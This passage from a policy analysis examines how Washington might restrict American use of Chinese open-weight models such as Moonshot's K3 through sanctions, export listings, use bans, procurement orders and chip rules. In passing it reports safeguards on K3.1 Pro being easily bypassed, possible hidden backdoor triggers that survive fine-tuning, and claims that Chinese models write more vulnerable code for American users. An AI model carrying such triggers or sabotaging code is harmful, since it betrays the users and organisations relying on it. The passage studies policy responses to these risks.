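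Instead of a ban, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests could lead to something like a ban on a particular model. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, according to Axios. K3.1 Pro might well fail, given how easily FAR.AI bypassed its safeguards. If it did, American officials couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing it in Beijing, so they would have to act mainly against Americans who host or use it. Unlike a ban on all Chinese models, such a rule would apply to American models too, and would leave small Chinese ones such as Qwen 3.8 alone if they fell below the threshold. Amodei accepts that testing would be effective only if it were global and Beijing cooperated.

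### Sacks's charge

David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote on X on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* cites a source close to the administration, who said that every three to five months leading laboratories or their allies had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

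If that is accurate, someone was privately asking for what Amodei publicly disowned. But the source is anonymous, Axios names no laboratory, and the words "or their allies" leave it unclear whether any laboratory made the request itself. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says this "has never been my goal". Outsiders can't check his motive, but if Anthropic's lobbyists asked for a ban, anyone in Washington could quote the company's published position back to them.

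Sacks's broader complaint is about *regulatory capture*, in which a company supports strict rules because it can afford to obey them and its rivals can't. Sacks repeated it in August, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt developers with low revenue or low training costs, or cover only the most advanced models. Sacks then wrote that any agency for regulating AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

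Kahn sides with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The exemptions address Sacks's objection for small developers, but they do less for a small company that depends on someone else's large model. Such a company would lose access to K3 if Moonshot refused to submit it for testing.

### Congress and security analysts

Cotton, too, asked for something narrower than a general ban. He wanted strict export controls, support for American open models, and a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese ones. The Pentagon already barred its contractors from using DeepSeek. In a letter to Lutnick on 29 July, the senator warned that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that audits give only limited assurance, which is a fair summary of the technical evidence. He also cited research by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton as showing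 that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users.

A ban on contractors using Chinese models could have wide effects. Cotton's main example is Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. Large defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write military software, and to keep those customers, Cursor would have to offer them another model. Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers, was considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products.

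In a letter described by Fortune (2026), Democratic senators warned that a "black-box U.S. Government process" for American models could help China. Customers who can't be sure of getting the newest American model have more reason to download a Chinese one.

Fortune also quotes an analyst, Bresnick, who was more concerned about cash-strapped start-ups quietly putting sensitive data into foreign models than about large companies. DoorDash, which signed the open letter, says it keeps its most sensitive work with an American provider. Bresnick's concern is a good reason for rules on where companies send data, but not for banning models they run on their own machines.

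The published proposals would affect a private American company that runs K3 in quite different ways.

| Proposal | Made by | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some Chinese equipment and models out of allied data centres | OpenAI, 2025 | None in America, but hosts abroad might drop K3 |
| Mandatory safety tests | Anthropic | Might lose K3 if it failed |
| Action against large-scale distillation | Anthropic | Depends on the penalty, since sanctions would stop payments to Moonshot |
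| Stricter chip controls | Anthropic, Cotton | Keeps K3, but later Chinese models might be weaker |
| Ban on use by government contractors | Cotton | Must replace K3 if it works for the government |

### Xi Jinping's appeal for openness

On 17 July, a week before Huang shared the letter, Xi Jinping also argued for openness in AI. Speaking in Shanghai, he called for "a symphony of global cooperation" and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which analysts took as a criticism of American export controls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, sees this as a problem for the American companies, because the leader of a rival country was making much the same case. Huang had once said that "China will win the AI race", which is hard to reconcile with his statement to Axios that the race has no endpoint.

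But people can recommend the same policy for opposite reasons. If Amazon's Ergo and other American open models replaced Kimi and Qwen around the world, the letter's signatories would get what they asked for, and Xi would lose influence that China was working to gain. The day before the speech, 29 countries had agreed to set up an AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places. Beijing's openness also had limits, since it was reportedly considering restrictions on foreign access to its best models. Huang and Xi do share an interest in looser chip controls, because Huang wants to sell chips and Xi wants to obtain them, but the letter doesn't mention those controls.

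### Who had moved by December

OpenAI and Google were missing from the first list of signatories but signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that had not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic was still absent from the list on 3 August, and its July statement was still on its website in late November.

By early December, three signatories (Meta, Reflection AI and Amazon) had released open models, which made the letter's case for American alternatives more convincing. Huang had shifted his emphasis towards national security in his testimony to Congress, but he had not withdrawn his support for the letter.

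## What Washington could restrict and what it did

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a ban on private American companies using Chinese models. Washington had instead kept some Chinese models out of government and made it harder for their developers to use advanced American chips. Officials could still attempt a ban. In July, Bessent threatened to use the Entity List and sanctions, but these act mainly on a developer's dealings with Americans and are poorly suited to stopping people from using model files they have already downloaded.

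### The plans officials dropped in 2025

The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models in 2025, a year before K3 appeared. Axios describes four plans. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered a public advisory about the laboratories, which would have discouraged American companies from using their models without forbidding it. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Commerce also circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models.

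According to Axios, officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four plans. Reuters gave a different explanation, cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A committee of several departments had approved adding DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

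Both explanations may be true, and under either one the plans could return. Some of the officials who opposed restrictions, such as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, have since left. If relations with Beijing got worse, the administration could list DeepSeek quickly because the committee has already approved the listing.

One source told Axios in July that the government was doing something "slower and more durable" than a ban, through purchasing rules, threats of listing and pressure on American users. That described the next few months well. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a new advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). This advisory was about copying, which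 gives an American company less reason to stop using a model than a warning about the company's own security would.

### Four tools and one software firm

Suppose an American firm sells an online service that checks contracts for hospitals. In August it downloaded K3 and fine-tuned it on old contracts, and it now runs the model on servers rented from an American company. It has never paid Moonshot. Its annual revenue is $10 million, with $8 million from private hospitals, $1.5 million from the Department of Veterans Affairs (a civilian agency), and $500,000 from military hospitals.

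| Tool | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Effect on the firm's existing copy of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone who supplies items covered by US export rules | Supplying a listed company without a licence | None |
| Treasury sanctions | All Americans | Paying or dealing with a sanctioned company | Unsettled |
| Commerce's powers over foreign technology | Companies and people under US jurisdiction | Whatever the order names, which can include use | Could make it illegal to run |
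| Government purchasing rules | Federal agencies and their contractors | Buying or using named products for government work | None outside government work |

### Why the Entity List leaves downloads alone

The Entity List controls only what people supply to a company. If Commerce listed Moonshot, American suppliers would need a licence to send it chips, software or technical information covered by the export rules. The contract firm sends Moonshot nothing, so it could keep using K3 and could also download K3.1 Pro. Axios writes that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", which overstates the effect on models with published weights.

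The Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, but Americans could still download the GLM models it released afterwards. CAISI, which is part of the department, ran one of them on its own servers in 2026.

A listing would cause more trouble for companies that work closely with Moonshot. The export rules don't cover published information, but they usually cover private technical information. If a company's engineers sent Moonshot unpublished code to get help with a fault, they would probably need a licence. A cloud provider would probably need one too if it shared its own methods for running K3 faster. Stan calls the list a "soft blacklist", and some banks and customers would probably avoid a listed company's models even where the law allowed them.

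### Whether sanctions cover published weights

Treasury sanctions are broader because they forbid dealings in both directions. If Moonshot were sanctioned, Americans could no longer pay for its service or sign the agreement that its licence requires of large hosts. The contract firm does neither, so its right to keep running K3 would depend on whether Moonshot still has a property interest in the downloaded copy and whether the copy counts as "informational materials", which sanctions law exempts.

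The closest precedent on property is *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), which concerned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The Treasury had sanctioned the service in 2022, including programs on a public network that no one could change or switch off. A federal appeals court ruled that these programs were not property because no one could own them or keep others from using them. No one can recall K3's weights either, but Moonshot still claims some rights over them by publishing them under a licence with conditions. The Treasury would therefore have a better argument than it had against Tornado Cash.

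The exemption comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the legal basis for most sanctions. Congress amended the act in 1988 and 1994 so that presidents could not use it to block the import of information or informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The law lists publications, films and compact discs as examples, but other things may qualify. In 2020, two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.

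Users of K3 could argue that a published file of numbers is information in the same sense. The Treasury would probably answer that the file is a working product, closer to a program than a book. The Treasury would have a stronger case against Moonshot's hosted service, because its regulations generally limit the exemption to material that already exists when the transaction takes place, and a hosted model generates each answer on request.

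The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in significant theft of American trade secrets. Sanctions under this law would be easier to defend if the Treasury based them on Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot recovered Claude's hidden reasoning rather than on the copying of Claude's ordinary answers.

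### Commerce's power to forbid use

Commerce has a more direct tool in a 2019 executive order, which lets it prohibit the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if it finds the risk to national security unacceptable. China is one of the designated adversaries. Because the order covers use, Commerce could in principle forbid the contract firm from running the copy it already has. The 2025 draft rules probably relied on the same power.

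Commerce first used this power to ban a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in the United States on 20 July and updates on 29 September. People who kept the software on their computers broke no law, but its protection soon got worse, because antivirus software needs frequent updates to recognise new threats. A downloaded model doesn't need updates to keep working, so K3 would check contracts as well a year after such an order as the day before.

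The Kaspersky ban also required businesses to stop reselling the software or building it into their own products. If Commerce copied this ban for K3, a hospital that ran the model for itself could keep using it, but the contract firm could no longer offer a service built on K3. The firm would have to find another model or lose its whole $10 million.

A ban on all use would be hard to enforce against a company that keeps the weights on a private server. The Commerce Department could more easily find the American hosts that advertise K3 and the firms that sell products based on it, so even a total ban would in practice mainly affect those companies.

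The 2019 order also rests on the emergency powers act, so the exemption for informational materials applies to it. Commerce banned Kaspersky's software anyway, presumably because it didn't regard a working program as information. K3's users would have to persuade a court that model weights, unlike a working program, are information.

The liability order that the White House considered in 2025 would have left Chinese models legal but made them more expensive to host. Suppose the contract firm pays its host $400,000 a year, and a breach would cost $50 million. If the host estimates the yearly chance of a breach at one in 1,000, its expected liability is $50,000, and it might raise its price by an eighth to cover it. If it estimates the chance at one in 100, its expected liability is $500,000, more than the firm pays it. Testing can't rule out the higher figure, because no available test can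 show that K3 has no backdoor.

This approach would at least give the host a reason to build a good sandbox, and it would cost little if Huang is right about how well sandboxes work. But an accidental flaw in an American model could cause the same breach, and it is hard to see why only hosts of Chinese models should be liable.

### Free speech

Congress could get around the exemption by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in 2024, but that law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is weaker for weights, which no one can read. But Americans also have some right to receive ideas from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist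 propaganda until the recipient asked for it.

The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The court accepted that China might get data on some 170 million American users, and treated that risk as a reason for the law unrelated to what anyone said on the app. That reasoning would help the government defend a ban on Moonshot's app and hosted service. It would help much less with a ban on downloaded copies of Moonshot's models, because running a copy does not by itself send data to Moonshot.

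The government would therefore need another reason to ban downloaded weights, and the risk of hidden triggers or insecure code would be a better one than political bias. Courts would apply their strictest test, which few laws pass, if Congress banned K3 because of the opinions in its answers. They would be more lenient toward a ban based on security risks, but might ask why a narrower rule, such as a mandatory sandbox, wouldn't be enough.

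### What the government may buy

The government faces much smaller legal obstacles when it restricts its own purchases, and it has done the most there. The defence act for fiscal 2026 bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent investment firm High Flyer, or "covered nations", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

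For civilian agencies, the government used a law written for suspect suppliers. In 2018 Congress created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews products that may endanger national security and recommends whether to exclude them. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that three agencies then decide for different parts of the executive branch, with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) deciding for civilian agencies. The intelligence director's office issued the law's first order in July 2025, excluding the software company Acronis, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

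On 20 October 2026 DHS published an order of this kind against DeepSeek. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products immediately, and to remove them from their systems or ask for an exception. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order is dated 24 July, three days after Huang's interview, so the department had made its decision almost three months before the public learned of it.

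Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, but Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't specify when the 60 days started. If they started in July, the deadline was 22 September, before the order was public. If they started at publication, the deadline is 19 December.

Most of the risks DHS lists come from DeepSeek's own service: servers in China, the personal data DeepSeek collects when people open an account, and flaws in its iPhone app. None of these applies to a copy of the model run on an American server. DHS adds only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That is a reasonable concern, but the order treats an American company's sealed copy the same way as the Chinese app.

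The contract firm could keep its government customers under this order because it uses K3, not DeepSeek. If it had chosen DeepSeek V4, it would have to replace the model or lose the $1.5 million from Veterans Affairs. It could still use DeepSeek for private hospitals. Such orders bind companies outside government only as contractors or subcontractors to federal agencies, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

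*China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (闫, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory. The word "sanctions" in the headline is misleading, because the order doesn't freeze DeepSeek's assets or stop private Americans from paying it. The article also describes a ban on products from "Chinese companies", though DHS named only DeepSeek and its affiliates.

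Alibaba's Qwen models face a separate restriction. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon already may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods or services even through a third party, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies*. Alibaba sued on 23 June, arguing that its listing had "no basis in fact or law". If the listing stands, a military hospital may be unable to buy software built on Qwen, although a court might have to decide whether a free Qwen model inside an American product counts as one of Alibaba's goods.

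### Two bills on Chinese models

Congress was considering stricter purchasing rules in the autumn. In June the Senate's armed services committee approved its defence bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, under Section 1651 the Defense Department would have to stop buying or using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate a month before K3 came out, so lawmakers were already worried about Chinese models before the July dispute.

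The section also covers "derivative models", which Zhou describes as models substantially derived from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation, merging with another model or quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). The contract firm's fine-tuned K3 is clearly a derivative. If the section became law, the firm would have to give up its $500,000 from military hospitals or build them another version.

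Deciding what to do about a partly distilled model would be much harder. Suppose the firm switches to Amazon's Ergo and fine-tunes it on 100,000 examples, 5,000 of which K3 generated. Whether 5% makes the model "substantially" derived from K3 would depend on how the Pentagon interprets the word. Neither the Pentagon nor a customer could easily find those examples by looking at the finished model, so they would have to rely on the firm's records. The bill's next section is about a "functional bill of materials" for AI, which may be meant to provide such records.

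The security case for covering fine-tuned models is stronger than the case for covering distilled ones. Any hidden trigger in K3 could easily survive fine-tuning. Distillation seems riskiest when the two models share a base architecture, and K3 and Ergo do not.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670, on 1 October. It would bar the whole federal government from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or American software that relies on those models. The ban would have limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, and the White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules. An earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act of 2025, would have required the acquisition council to keep a public list of forbidden models, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial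 AI Act* (2025).

Under the FIREWALL Act, the contract firm could not sell its K3 product to Veterans Affairs or the military, so $2 million of its revenue would be at risk. It could offer those customers a version based on Ergo and keep K3 for the private hospitals, but it would have to test and update two versions. Many firms in this position would probably move all their customers to the American model. If this firm did, the private hospitals, which account for 80% of its revenue, would lose K3 too, although the law doesn't apply to them. Zhou expects a "chilling effect" of this kind among companies that serve government, defence or regulated industries.

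Some lawmakers want to act against distillation without restricting any model. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a House proposal for the government's standards agency to advise American companies on stopping foreign distillation. The proposal would not require the contract firm to change anything.

### Which measures Huang's case counts against

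Huang defended the freedom of private companies, so his case applies most directly to a Commerce Department order against using K3. Such an order would bar the contract firm from using the model, however carefully the firm had tested and isolated it. It would also restrict a technology instead of particular harmful uses, which Huang said governments should avoid doing.

His case applies less to sanctions on Moonshot, since he accepted that misconduct should have consequences. But sanctions would also hurt American hosts and their customers, who had no part in the misconduct. An Entity List entry fits his principle better because it would penalise Moonshot without restricting downloaded copies. It might add little, since American rules already bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips.

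Purchasing rules are a harder case because a government may be more cautious than a private buyer, and Huang's economic arguments don't oblige it to buy Chinese models. Still, his point about downloads is a fair answer to most of the reasons DHS gave for removing DeepSeek. If the department is worried about data going to China, it could forbid the app and the hosted service but let agencies run isolated copies.

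The rule on derivative models conflicts with Huang's suggestion that fine-tuning and guardrails make a downloaded model safe. The evidence on this point favours the senators, at least for military use, but a good sandbox may be enough for a company that uses the model only to check hospital contracts.

### The November rule on chips

The most important new restriction concerned chips, not models. Chinese developers that couldn't buy Nvidia's newest processors could still rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill against this practice, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

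On 16 November Commerce issued a rule with a similar aim. It restricts the sale of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). One of the five is presumably Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had used restricted chips. The rule is an interim final rule, which a department can put into effect before addressing public comments.

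Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang, who had resigned four days earlier. The House vote shows that the idea predated the scandal. John Moolenaar, chair of the House China committee, said the rule would close "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

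The administration had been much more willing to allow exports of older chips. By 11 May, Commerce had approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. These included 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, both of which the Pentagon listed as military companies four weeks later. The approved chips were not necessarily sold, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The figures come from a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

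The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers are in serious trouble because the rule came just as American laboratories were making distillation harder. A developer that can no longer collect Claude's reasoning needs more computing power to find its own good training methods, and the rule makes that power harder to rent.

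The effect on American users will take longer to appear. Moonshot trained K3 and K3.1 Pro before the rule, and the contract firm's copy works as well as before. If later Chinese models are late or weaker, the firm will have less reason to choose them, and American open models may overtake them without a ban. But the rule may also push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips faster, as Huang warned.

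### The position in December

Zhou wrote in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. By early December, there were no public reports that it had done so since or that the Treasury had sanctioned one. Z.ai was the only leading developer on the list, and Commerce had added it long before the dispute.

Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions in July, but by November his emphasis had moved from models to chips. On 20 November he told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that "the remote access has been curtailed". He was talking about chip exports, and he neither withdrew the July threat nor announced any action on it.

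Neither bill was law when Zhou wrote, and there was no report of either passing by early December. The Senate's section 1651 had the better chance. Lawfare notes that most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has been part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. But the House and Senate must agree on a single text, and negotiators could weaken or remove the section. If the FIREWALL Act did not pass before the congressional term ended on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
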